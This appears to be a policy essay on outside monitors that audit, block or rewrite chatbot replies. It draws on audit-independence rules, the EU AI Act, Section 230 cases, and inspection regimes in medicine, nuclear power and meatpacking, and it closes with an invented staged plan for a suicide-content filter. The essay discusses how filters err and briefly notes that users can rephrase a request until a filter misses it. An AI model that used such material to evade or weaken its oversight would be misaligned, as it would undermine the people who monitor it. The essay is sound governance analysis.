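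The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, has binding rules that address these worries. In judging whether an auditor is independent, it considers whether a service would leave the auditor checking its own work or acting as the client's management. Auditors generally may not operate a client's financial information system if they will later audit its output. Congress put similar bans into the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 after the energy company Enron collapsed. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had also done internal audit work for the company, and in 2000 Enron paid it slightly more for other services than for the audit.

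An AI auditor that ran a live filter would later have to audit its own work. Suppose it starts filtering a pharmacy's chatbot in January and audits the chatbot in December. If it finds that dangerous answers reached customers, it has to report that its own filter failed. Manheim and Homewood argue that an outside control on a system's outputs should be evaluated together with the system, and on that view the filter is part of what the auditor is auditing. Deciding what customers may read is also management's job, even if the auditor does it well.

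One reply is that one body can audit and another can intervene, which is roughly how American aviation works. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and makes recommendations, while the Federal Aviation Administration can order airlines to act on them. Congress made the board fully independent in the 1970s, partly because its investigators might have to criticize the government's own transport agencies.

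This separation addresses the self-review problem, but it gives two outside bodies access, which adds to the security risk, and each may blame the other when something goes wrong. The two bodies also have to be independent of each other. Accounting rules generally treat a firm and its affiliates as one auditor, so by that standard a separate filter team within the audit firm or an affiliate wouldn't be enough.

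Some companies already sell both tests and filters. Gray Swan, an American security startup, tests AI models for their developers and sells Cygnal, a filter for live systems. Robust Intelligence, which Cisco bought in 2024, sold a testing service and an "AI firewall". Offering both is not improper, and a company that builds attacks probably builds better filters. But such a company gains if its tests make a model look dangerous before the client buys a filter and make the filtered system look safe afterwards.

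Antivirus software has a similar problem. Goldman points out in *This Case Keeps Wrecking Internet Law* that a free trial that identifies more threats scares more users into paying for the full version.

### Permission, notice and appeal

A monitor can get its authority from the user, from the company whose product it filters, or from a law. A user or company can consent only for what they control, so neither can authorize a monitor to filter everyone's conversations.

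A law could give outside monitors the power to block or change outputs, but the monitors would then be enforcing the government's view of what people may read. American courts are wary of this even for small matters. *Ninth Circuit Rejects NetChoice's Attack on California's Addictive Feed Regulation*, from the digital privacy group EPIC, describes a ruling on a California law about children's social media. The court upheld much of the law but blocked a provision on hiding "like" counts, because the state could instead encourage websites to "offer voluntary content filters". A compulsory filter on political or medical answers would surely be harder to defend in court.

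Users should be able to find out when a monitor has blocked an answer to them, whoever authorized the monitor. A useful notice states who blocked the reply, under which rule, and how to object. It can name the rule ("drug doses") without revealing the words that triggered it, since knowing those words would help people get around the filter. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires something similar for social media posts. A platform that removes a post must generally give reasons and consider a complaint, and it may not leave the decision on the complaint entirely to a program. Those rights are for people who post content, so they fit a chatbot's replies poorly.

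A monitor that blocks outputs needs staff to handle appeals. The two-check filter in the billion-answer example wrongly blocked about 50,000 replies a day. If 2% of the affected users appealed and each appeal took ten minutes, the monitor would need about 21 people working eight-hour days, which a large service could afford. Appeals should be decided by people who didn't write the rule. The developer should be able to appeal too, since a bad rule can damage its product.

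Concentrated control is harder to fix. Suppose three chatbots have separate filters, each with a 10% chance of wrongly blocking some legitimate topic. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three block it is only one in 1,000, so a user blocked by one can almost always get an answer from another. If one outside body filters all three, that chance rises to 10%, and a user blocked by one is blocked by all of them. A government or company that wanted to suppress the topic would also need to pressure only one organization.

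If outside monitors can block or change outputs, someone has to be accountable for their mistakes. Manheim and Homewood propose that organizations write down, for each safeguard, which risks it addresses, what role people play, how it can fail and when it will be reviewed. An outside monitor could publish such a record, and its contract could name who compensates users harmed by a wrong block. If the monitor had to pay, it would have a reason to make fewer wrong blocks, which would correct some of its bias toward blocking.

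### When a monitor becomes a provider under EU law

In the European Union, a monitor that changes a system may take on the legal duties of the company that built it. The EU's AI Act puts most of its duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, on the "provider". The European Commission's *Article 25* page, which has the law as amended in July 2026, lists three ways in which a third party becomes the provider of such a system:

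- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of another system, including a general-purpose one, so that the system becomes high-risk.

The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a substantial modification as a change that is made after a system goes on the market or into service and that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment. That assessment shows that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with those requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed it.

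Applied to outside monitors, the rules would probably work out like this:

| What the monitor does | Does it become the provider? |
|---|---|
| Hides a dangerous reply from an ordinary chatbot | Probably not, because the chatbot isn't high-risk and its purpose stays the same |
| Adapts that chatbot to decide which emergency patients a hospital sees first | Yes, because the new purpose is high-risk |
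| Withholds suspicious shortlists from a hiring tool, as the tool's provider had planned | Probably not, because the assessment covered it |
| Reorders the shortlists because the tool ranks women too low, without the provider having planned for it | Quite possibly, because the change may affect the tool's accuracy |

The case in the last row is uncomfortable because the monitor may be correcting a real injustice. But an employer who relies on the new ranking needs someone to be responsible for it, and the company that built the tool never tested that ranking.

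In many cases it is unclear whether a change counts as a substantial modification. Schnurr asks whether a retailer makes one if it only changes the scoring weights and the shortlist cut-off through the vendor's own settings. The system's risks may change even if its code does not. He also notes that the test fits general-purpose chatbots badly, because they have no initial conformity assessment to compare a change with. He worries that a low threshold would turn many ordinary business users into providers. The ambiguity he describes is real, though Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the companies that supported or contributed to the series his paper appeared in, and they might prefer a high threshold.

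A monitor that becomes the provider takes on a lot of work. According to the European Commission's *Recital 128* page, a high-risk system changed in this way should count as a new system and undergo a new conformity assessment. The original provider is no longer considered the provider of the modified system, but it must generally give the new provider technical documentation, information about known failure modes and targeted technical access for testing. This duty does not apply if the original provider had clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

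Changing an AI system could give a monitor a legal right to inspect it, which an auditor that only wants to observe might not have. But the monitor could then hardly claim to be an independent auditor of that system.

A different test applies to changing a general-purpose model itself. According to *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, a guide by the law firm Freshfields, the Commission assumes a modification is significant if it uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. A filter outside the model uses no computing power to modify it, and ordinary fine-tuning would normally stay far below the limit.

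None of this has been properly tested yet. The Act's rules for hiring tools and the other high-risk uses on its main list apply from December 2, 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. The Commission was still preparing its guidelines on substantial modification when Schnurr wrote in June 2026.

### Section 230 and blocking tools

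Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act of 1996 is best known for protecting websites from lawsuits over what their users post, but subsection (c)(2) also protects blocking. Part A covers online services and users who in good faith restrict access to material they consider "obscene", "excessively violent", "harassing" or "otherwise objectionable". Part B covers those who give others the technical means to do so.

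*Enigma Software Group USA, LLC v. Malwarebytes, Inc* (Schroeder, 2019), a Ninth Circuit opinion, describes a perverse incentive that discouraged online services from filtering content. In 1995 a New York court held that because the online service Prodigy had chosen to filter posts, it was liable for the offensive ones it missed. A service that filtered nothing would have been safer. Congress passed a bill to remove that risk, and its supporters argued that parents were better placed than government officials to decide what children should see.

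In 2009 the same court held in *Zango v. Kaspersky* that makers of security software could use this protection. Judge Raymond Fisher worried about how far it might extend. *Ninth Circuit Restricts Immunity for Filtering Objectionable Content*, a commentary by the law firm Cooley, quotes his suggestion of "some requirement that blocking be consistent with user choice".

His worry reached the courts when Enigma sued Malwarebytes. Both companies sell security software, and for eight years neither flagged the other's products. In October 2016 Malwarebytes changed its criteria, and its software began quarantining two of Enigma's programs as threats. Enigma claimed that Malwarebytes did this to take its customers. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit ruled 2–1 that the protection doesn't cover blocking "driven by anticompetitive animus". The dissenting judge thought the court was adding a limit that Congress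 had not written.

The court decided only that Enigma's accusations were enough for the case to continue. The Northern District of California's *Order Denying Defendant's Renewed Motion to Dismiss Second Amended Complaint* summarizes a second appeal, in 2023, in which the Ninth Circuit held that "malicious" and "threat" were statements of fact that Enigma could challenge as false advertising, but that "potentially unwanted program" was too vague. In the latest major ruling, in June 2024, the trial judge refused to dismiss the remaining claims but did not decide whether Malwarebytes had done anything wrong.

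Goldman, a law professor who had supported Malwarebytes at an earlier stage, fears that security companies will stop flagging competitors' software even when it is dangerous. But the exception is fairly narrow. Goldman's *Section 230 Protects Classifying Non-Competitive Software as a Threat* describes a later case in which Malwarebytes kept its protection because the company it had blocked wasn't a competitor.

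Ethan Zuckerman, a professor at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tried to use Part B before anyone had sued him. He wanted to release Unfollow Everything 2.0, a browser extension that would let Facebook users empty their newsfeeds by unfollowing all their friends, groups and pages at once. Facebook's owner, Meta, had threatened the developer of a similar earlier tool, so Zuckerman asked a court to declare that Section 230 protected him. EFF's *Amici Brief in Support of Plaintiff Ethan Zuckerman* (2024), from three civil liberties groups, argued that Congress had meant to protect tools that empower users.

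The court dismissed the case on November 22, 2024, without deciding the question, because Zuckerman had not yet built the tool and the judge would have had to guess how it worked. He may sue again, but the Knight Institute, which represented him, lists the case as concluded on its *Zuckerman v. Meta Platforms, Inc* page.

Even a win might not have helped him much. Goldman notes in *Attempt to Weaponize Section 230(c)(2)(B) Fails on Ripeness Grounds* that protection from lawsuits is not a right of access, and that Facebook might still have blocked the extension by technical means. Similarly, Section 230 might stop a chatbot developer from winning damages over a monitor that filters outputs in the browser, but it wouldn't require the developer to let the monitor onto its servers.

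Section 230's protection has also become less convenient. On August 10, 2026, the Ninth Circuit ruled in a case against Meta and TikTok that Section 230 "merely provides a defense to liability", as quoted in MLex's *Ninth Circuit says Section 230 can't provide Meta, TikTok immunity* (2026). EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can't Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses* (2026) explains that a company that loses an early ruling on Section 230 must therefore generally wait for the trial court to finish before appealing. A small maker of filters could run out of money before it gets to appeal.

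A filter that hides a chatbot's replies fits the wording of Part B fairly well, but an AI company whose filter hid a rival chatbot's answers would have the same problem as Malwarebytes. A monitor that rewrites answers is harder to fit, because the law protects restricting access to material, and the monitor also supplies material of its own.

### A filter the user installed

Outside intervention is easiest to justify when users choose it for themselves. Suppose a woman recovering from an eating disorder installs a browser extension that hides calorie targets and fasting tips in any chatbot's replies. She doesn't have to prove that the harm is fast or that developers are greedy, because the filter changes only her own screen and she can switch it off. The developer has little ground for complaint.

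The question gets harder if the extension changes after the woman installs it. Enigma alleged that when users restored one of Enigma's programs from quarantine, Malwarebytes's software quarantined it again as soon as they tried to run it. If that is true, the software was overriding the people who had installed it. The woman agreed to hide diet advice, so the extension's maker should tell her before adding anything else to the list of what it hides, and should let her view a hidden passage if she insists.

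Consent is also weaker when one person installs the filter and another has to use it. A parent can reasonably hide pornography from a ten-year-old, but a filter that hides advice about abuse from a fifteen-year-old could protect the person abusing her.

### A silent rewrite of a political answer

Suppose a voter asks a chatbot how a proposed tax would affect her, and it replies that the tax would probably cost her household about $200 a year. An outside monitor considers this reply misleading and changes it to "most households would notice little difference", and the voter sees only the new version.

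The case for intervening fails on almost every point when a monitor rewrites an AI's claim about taxes without telling the user. She has weeks to check the claim, so a published correction would be enough. The monitor may be no more impartial about taxes than the developer. The user can't appeal a change she doesn't know about, and if the new sentence is wrong, she will blame the developer.

A false polling date on election day would be a better candidate for intervention, because the harm is immediate and anyone can check the date. Even then, the monitor could tell users it had blocked the date and link to the election office.

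Visible blocking is easier to justify than silent modification, even when both are well intended. Users who see that an answer was blocked can look elsewhere, but they have no reason to if the monitor replaces it without telling them. Both methods can withhold true information, but a rewrite can also introduce false information. Silent rewriting also misleads other auditors. A tester using an ordinary account would attribute the monitor's words to the model, and the developer might never learn of the fault that the monitor kept correcting.

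Developers can fairly reply that they already shape answers through training and system prompts without marking each change. But users know whose chatbot they are using, while they don't know that an outside monitor has changed the answer. A short label such as "edited by an outside monitor", with a link to the original, would remove much of the objection, though showing the original would defeat the purpose of the edit if it contained instructions for a weapon.

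### A block that withholds emergency advice

A man finds his brother unconscious after taking opioids and asks a chatbot what to do. The chatbot's reply correctly advises him to call an ambulance, give naloxone (a drug that reverses opioid overdoses), and give another dose if his brother hasn't responded after two or three minutes. An outside filter meant to stop advice on drug use blocks the reply because it contains "opioids" and "another dose".

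Here the need for speed is an argument against blocking, because an appeal that takes an hour is useless, and so is a perfectly worded notice. The usual assumption that a wrong block does far less harm than a harmful reply no longer holds. If either mistake could kill someone, then c equals H in the formula above, so the filter should block only replies that are more likely than not to be harmful, and a threshold of 0.1% would be dangerously low.

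In an emergency, the monitor could avoid most of the danger by always replacing the blocked text with the ambulance number and first-aid instructions that doctors had approved in advance, clearly marked as a replacement. It could also test the filter on real emergency questions before switching it on.

If a monitor's filter mistakenly blocks lifesaving medical advice and the patient dies, responsibility should fall mainly on the monitor, which wrote the rule, and partly on the deployer if it accepted the filter without arranging a fallback. An American court might disagree, because the monitor could argue that Section 230 protects it for blocking material it considered objectionable. It is unclear whether that protection covers mistakes like this one. A deployer can settle part of this beforehand with a contract that makes the monitor liable for wrong blocks. If the monitor refuses, the deployer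 has a good reason not to let it block medical answers.

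## When an auditor's powers should grow or be withdrawn

A monitor's record of finding faults mostly demonstrates a different skill from the one needed to block outputs, though a monitor seeking that power will usually cite the record.

Suppose an independent monitor screens a million donated replies for encouragement to suicide. Its program flags 1,000, staff spend several weeks reading them, and the monitor publishes the 100 that are clearly dangerous. A panel of clinicians agrees with the monitor on 97 of those, which is an excellent record for an observer. But if the same program had been blocking replies live, staff would have had no time to read the flagged replies first, and users would have lost all 1,000. Most of those were probably harmless, as is usually the case when a filter looks for something rare.

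A bad record is more informative. A monitor that makes false accusations, leaks transcripts or hides a payment from the developer's rival should not get control of a live filter, however accurate the filter is. So good observation is necessary for the power to block, but it isn't sufficient. Each new power needs its own evidence:

| Power the monitor wants | Evidence that supports it | Evidence that falls short |
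|---|---|---|
| Access to records or model internals | Accurate reports, good security, no hidden conflicts of interest | Technical skill alone |
| Priority for its flags | The share of earlier flags that reviewers upheld | The number of flags it sent |
| Blocking | Error rates on live traffic, delay, reliability and a working appeals process | Accurate reports that staff had weeks to check |
| Rewriting | Everything that blocking needs, plus checks of the new text | A low error rate at blocking |

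Medicine, nuclear power and meatpacking have long had to decide how much power to give the people who watch for danger.

### Drug trials: advice to stop

A data monitoring committee is a group of experts who review a clinical trial's results while the trial is still running. The sponsor, often a drug company, sets up the committee, but the committee works independently. It sees "unblinded" data, which show which patients received the drug, and advises the sponsor to continue, change or end the trial, according to Morgan Lewis' *FDA Releases Guidance on Data Monitoring Committees for Clinical Trial Management* (2024).

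The committee can only advise. Hall Render's *Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024) explains that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires a committee only for certain emergency research, in which doctors may treat patients who can't consent. For other trials, the FDA's draft *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024) offers non-binding recommendations. The FDA itself can halt a trial by placing it on "clinical hold".

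A recommendation to stop depends on the balance of benefits and risks. The FDA Law Blog notes that the threshold for recommending a stop may be higher than for reporting a serious risk to the FDA. A committee might want the agency to know about a dangerous side effect and still advise continuing because the drug seems to do more good than harm. Similarly, an AI monitor could sensibly accept weaker evidence for reporting than for blocking.

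The sponsor makes the decision, so there is no formal appeal against the committee's advice. Statistical rules also constrain the committee, usually by requiring stronger evidence at early looks. If it looked at the accumulating data five times and treated any result significant at the 5% level as decisive, it would have about a 14% chance of a false alarm even if the drug did nothing. The same problem would arise if a monitor could apply for more power every week, since it would eventually qualify by chance.

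A trial also has a control group, which shows what happens to patients who don't get the drug, but a filter that runs on every reply has no such comparison. A committee that meets every few months can judge a filter's overall results, but it meets too rarely to judge individual answers while users wait for them.

### Nuclear plants: inspectors who observe and report

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear power plant. They visit control rooms, read operators' logs, watch repairs and talk to staff. The NRC says the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 authorizes inspections.

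When the inspectors find a safety-significant problem, they promptly tell the plant's operators and, if necessary, NRC managers, and the agency considers enforcement if the problem is serious enough (NRC). The agency can order a shutdown, as it did at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania in 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. A company that receives an order can generally ask for a hearing.

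A board of at least three people examines the inspectors before they qualify, and they take refresher training every three years. They must disclose existing relationships with plant staff, and none may stay at one plant for more than seven years. That limit applies even to inspectors who have done nothing wrong, because living and working near the same people for years can make anyone less objective.

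Resident inspection at nuclear plants grew in stages. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders* describes a pilot from June 1974 to October 1976, formal adoption in 1977 and 20 inspectors in 1978. The Three Mile Island accident in 1979 sped up the expansion, and every operating site had inspectors by 1981. The program reached more plants, but the inspectors' job is still to observe and report.

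Inspectors who can't shut down a reactor can still be useful. "We have found stuff the plants did not find," a Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) staff member told CNN in a report carried by the television station KQ2. The NRC has an interest in presenting its inspectors favorably, but it would be surprising if they had found nothing.

This arrangement works best when there is time to call the regulator. Many problems at a nuclear plant, such as poor maintenance, develop slowly enough for that. Calling the regulator would be too slow if a chatbot were encouraging a user to kill herself.

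### Meat plants: inspectors who can stop the line

Inspectors from the US Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS) have much more immediate power. *Rules of Practice* (eCFR, 1999, current to July 2026) allows them to hold products, reject equipment, and slow or stop production lines. They can do this when conditions are insanitary, products are contaminated or mislabeled, livestock are treated inhumanely, or conditions prevent the agency from determining whether a product is safe. Because of the last trigger, a plant can't avoid a stop by keeping inspectors from seeing what they need.

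An inspector who takes such an action must immediately tell the plant what the action is and the reason for it. The plant can appeal within 30 days of receiving written notice, starting with the inspector's immediate supervisor. Appealing to the supervisor is probably quick, but it isn't very independent.

The agency must follow more procedure for larger interventions. For some recurring faults, it must give the plant notice and three business days to respond before suspending inspection. In other cases, such as when a plant has shipped contaminated meat, it can act without notice. FSIS's *EIAO Rules of Practice*, a set of training slides, also describes both an opportunity for correction and immediate action against imminent threats. Only the head of the agency can file a complaint to withdraw inspection. Withdrawal can close the business because plants generally can't sell meat across state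 lines without federal inspection.

An AI monitor could follow the same pattern, with the power to immediately hold a single reply but not to suspend the whole chatbot. But a stop is riskier for a chatbot than for a meat plant. Meat can wait in a cold store while someone reviews the inspector's decision, whereas first-aid advice may be useless after ten minutes. Clinicians may also disagree about whether a reply was supportive or dangerous, while a laboratory can often confirm contamination. Finally, meat inspectors are government employees acting under a detailed law, and an independent AI auditor has no such authority unless someone grants it.

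### Europe's experts and the power to recall

The European Union's AI Act separates inspection from intervention in a similar way. *Article 92* allows the European Commission's AI Office to evaluate a general-purpose model to judge compliance when information from the company isn't enough, or to investigate a systemic risk, for example after an alert from a panel of scientists. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

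Those experts could get deep access. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the Commission to request the weights, the source code and as much access as the company's own employees have. Experts may also modify the system's state while interacting with the model. This write access is only for evaluation and does not let them change what the public receives.

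The Commission can also require the company to switch off logs of the evaluators' work, which helps prevent the company from learning what they are testing. This conflicts with ordinary security advice, because logs help catch anyone who misuses the access. A separate body could resolve this conflict by keeping the log.

When choosing experts, the Commission must consider shared ownership or staff, and contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. It may dismiss an expert who loses independence or handles secrets carelessly. The company's objection is grounds for dismissal only if the company proves "manifestly and unequivocally" that the expert doesn't meet the legal criteria. Those criteria include the ability to work accurately, but the regulation doesn't provide for routine re-checks of an expert's findings.

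The power to intervene belongs to the European Commission. According to its *Article 93* page, it may ask a company to comply with its obligations, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A company that ignores such a request risks a fine. The article requires an evaluation to have raised a "serious and substantiated concern" before the Commission requests measures to reduce a risk, but doesn't repeat this condition for a recall. A court would probably still expect strong evidence, because EU law requires measures to be proportionate.

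In urgent cases, the Commission can act before it opens formal proceedings. The implementing regulation lets it order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if there is a risk of serious damage and initial evidence of a violation.

These powers took effect on August 2, 2026 (WSGR, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). They covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). In September, after the incidents with OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman pointed out that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

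The Commission had not gone that far by December 6. A spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" to OpenAI and Anthropic and was assessing their replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Formal investigations may open in December or January. The companies could argue that the Act's research exemption applies because the incidents happened during testing.

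Some campaigners want the Commission to move faster. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter that calls for every available step, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market, and argues that the EU relies too heavily on companies' own declarations. An evaluation would reduce that reliance and show whether appointed experts can do the job, which nobody can yet judge from experience.

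### The Gujarat experiment

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat provides unusually good evidence on how to keep auditors honest. Factories had to submit yearly pollution audits, but they chose and paid their own auditors. They reported paying about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, less than it would usually cost to take all the measurements properly, so some auditors were probably not taking them.

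Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to test a different system. They took 473 factories and randomly assigned about half to new rules:

- The researchers chose each factory's auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, whatever the audit found.
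- Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of the readings without warning, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
- In the second year, the most accurate auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. The new rules cut such reports by about 80%. Factories under the new rules then reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, a modest improvement that came mostly from the worst polluters.

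The terms auditors worked under seem to have mattered more than their character. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the improvement remained when the researchers compared each firm's work under the two systems.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed, though some weaker evidence suggests that paying for accuracy helped. The results are still a good reason not to let an AI developer choose, pay and supervise its own auditor. Using an unpaid auditor solves only part of the problem, since METR took no payment from Anthropic but still needed Anthropic to give it access.

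The Gujarat experiment can't show whether auditors should have the power to block, because its auditors only reported and the regulator punished violations, sometimes by closing factories or cutting off their electricity. The auditors were also too lenient, while a monitor that can block may well be too strict. Random re-checks could help with both problems, but only if reviewers examine wrong blocks as carefully as missed harms.

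### An illustration: a monitor for encouragement to suicide

The path below is an invented example, and its thresholds are rough judgments rather than research findings.

Suppose a chatbot gives ten million replies a day, and a nonprofit monitor wants to block those that encourage suicide or explain how to do it. A regulator decides what the monitor may do, and has the legal authority and the deployer's cooperation needed for each step. A panel of clinicians checks the monitor's work. The regulator picks the panel and pays it from a central fund, so neither the monitor nor the developer can replace a reviewer it dislikes.

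| Step | Duration | What the panel checks | What the monitor needs to go further |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public observation | At least 6 months | A random 20% of the monitor's reports | 90% confirmed, no leaks, no hidden conflicts of interest |
| Shadow mode | At least 3 months | 2,000 would-be blocks and 500 planted tests | No more than 100 wrong blocks per million replies, no more than 1% of blocks hitting supportive replies, 85% of tests caught |
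| Blocking for a tenth of users | 90 days at most | The same measures on live blocks, plus appeals and a comparison with other users | The same thresholds, 95% of appeals answered within 15 minutes, no sign that blocking leaves users worse off |
| Renewal | 180 days at most | Every measure again, on new data | A new decision by the regulator |

During public observation, the monitor studies public posts, its own test conversations and chats that users donate. If its reports prove accurate, it earns permission to run its filter in shadow mode.

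In shadow mode, the filter receives a copy of each exchange and records what it would have blocked, but it doesn't block any replies. Anthropic tested its newest weapons filter this way. The developer's own safeguards stay on throughout.

Suppose the monitor's filter would have blocked 1,000 replies a day. The panel reads 2,000 of these, chosen at random from the three months and mixed with replies the filter allowed, so that reviewers can't assume every reply is dangerous. They judge that 400 of the 2,000 should have been blocked. That suggests about 200 correct blocks and 800 wrong ones a day, or 80 wrong blocks per million replies, which is within the limit.

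Many of the wrong blocks would do little harm, such as one that hides a scene from a crime novel. But suppose 60 of the 2,000 were supportive replies to people in crisis, such as one urging a user to call her sister. That is 3% of the blocks, or about 30 people a day. The monitor would fail this test even though its overall error rate is acceptable.

It retrains the filter and tests it for another three months. This time, only 10 of the 2,000 would-be blocks are supportive replies. The 95% confidence interval for that share runs from about 0.2% to 0.9%, below the 1% limit. The regulator allows no more than two attempts a year, so that the monitor can't keep trying until it passes by chance.

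Missed harms are harder to count because they are rare. If the filter misses 20 dangerous replies a day out of ten million, the panel would have to read about half a million replies to find one by chance. Instead, the panel adds 500 scripted exchanges to the monitor's copy of the traffic, where no user can see them. If the filter catches 450, its catch rate is 90%, plus or minus about three percentage points. The rate for real conversations could be lower, since harm in them may be less obvious than in scripted ones.

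Shadow mode creates a moral problem because the monitor would detect about 200 dangerous replies a day and let them reach users. It should therefore alert the developer immediately whenever the filter flags a reply. If there are 1,000 alerts a day and each takes a minute to review, the developer would need about two reviewers on duty at busy times and fewer at quiet times.

Shadow mode also can't show how people react to a block. Users might call a crisis line, rephrase the question until the filter misses it, or switch to another chatbot. The first blocking power therefore covers a randomly chosen tenth of users, so that the regulator can compare them with everyone else. Suicides would be too rare to compare over 90 days, but the panel could compare how many users in each group opened the crisis-line link, received a dangerous reply later in the conversation, or stopped using the service.

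When the filter blocks a reply, the user sees a crisis number, the monitor's name, the rule and an appeal button. A trained reviewer who doesn't work for the monitor answers within 15 minutes and releases the reply if the block was wrong. If the user still disagrees, the clinicians' panel decides within five working days. The developer can also appeal to the panel against the rule itself.

For each decision, the log contains the time, filter version, rule, score, delay and result of any appeal, but not the user's name. The regulator and the developer receive copies immediately, so the monitor can't quietly change a record later. The panel keeps the text of sampled and appealed exchanges under separate security and deletes it 30 days after the renewal decision or the end of any appeal.

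The filter's login credentials expire after 90 days, and blocking stops unless the regulator renews them. A renewal lasts up to 180 days and can cover more users, but not more topics. To block advice about eating disorders, for example, a monitor has to test a filter for that topic from the beginning. A major update to the chatbot also sends the filter back to shadow mode for two weeks, because the filter's old error rates may no longer apply.

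Some problems can't wait for the expiry date. The regulator's duty officer can switch off the filter at any hour if:

- it blocks emergency advice or replies outside its rule
- the number of blocks in an hour rises to more than three times the usual level
- someone steals the monitor's credentials or alters the log
- the monitor turns out to have hidden a financial interest.

The deployer can also switch the filter off in an emergency, but it might misuse this power to get rid of an inconvenient monitor. It must therefore publish its reason within 24 hours, and the filter comes back on after three working days unless the panel confirms the removal. A monitor that makes an honest technical mistake returns to shadow mode. If it deceives, it loses all access to live traffic, though it can still study public replies.

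### When each step leads to the next

Expanding a monitor's powers gradually can make further expansion almost automatic. By the time the regulator decides on renewal, the monitor has hired staff and the developer may have let its own filter deteriorate. Ending the program would then look dangerous even if there were little evidence that the program worked. Each request for more power would seem small, and after a widely reported suicide, few officials would want to argue for less blocking. In nuclear inspection, an accident sped up an expansion that was already under way, though that expansion was probably justified.

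The best reply is that powers should lapse unless someone renews them. The monitor then has to show that it still deserves them, so critics don't have to campaign to take them away. The rule should also cover a new topic only after a separate test, which prevents success with answers about suicide from becoming an argument for blocking answers about politics.

Expiry dates don't guarantee a serious review, however. The US Congress renewed the foreign surveillance power known as Section 702 in 2012, 2018 and 2024. Another surveillance power, Section 215 of the Patriot Act, did expire in March 2020, when Congress failed to agree on a renewal. An expiry date can therefore end a power, but only if the people who decide on renewal are willing to let it lapse.

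They will find this easier if the developer must keep its own filter working, because users won't lose all protection when the monitor's power ends. A late meeting or a missing report could still end a useful filter. In the example above, the panel could reduce that risk by starting its review on day 60, and the regulator could allow one 14-day extension if the panel needed more time.
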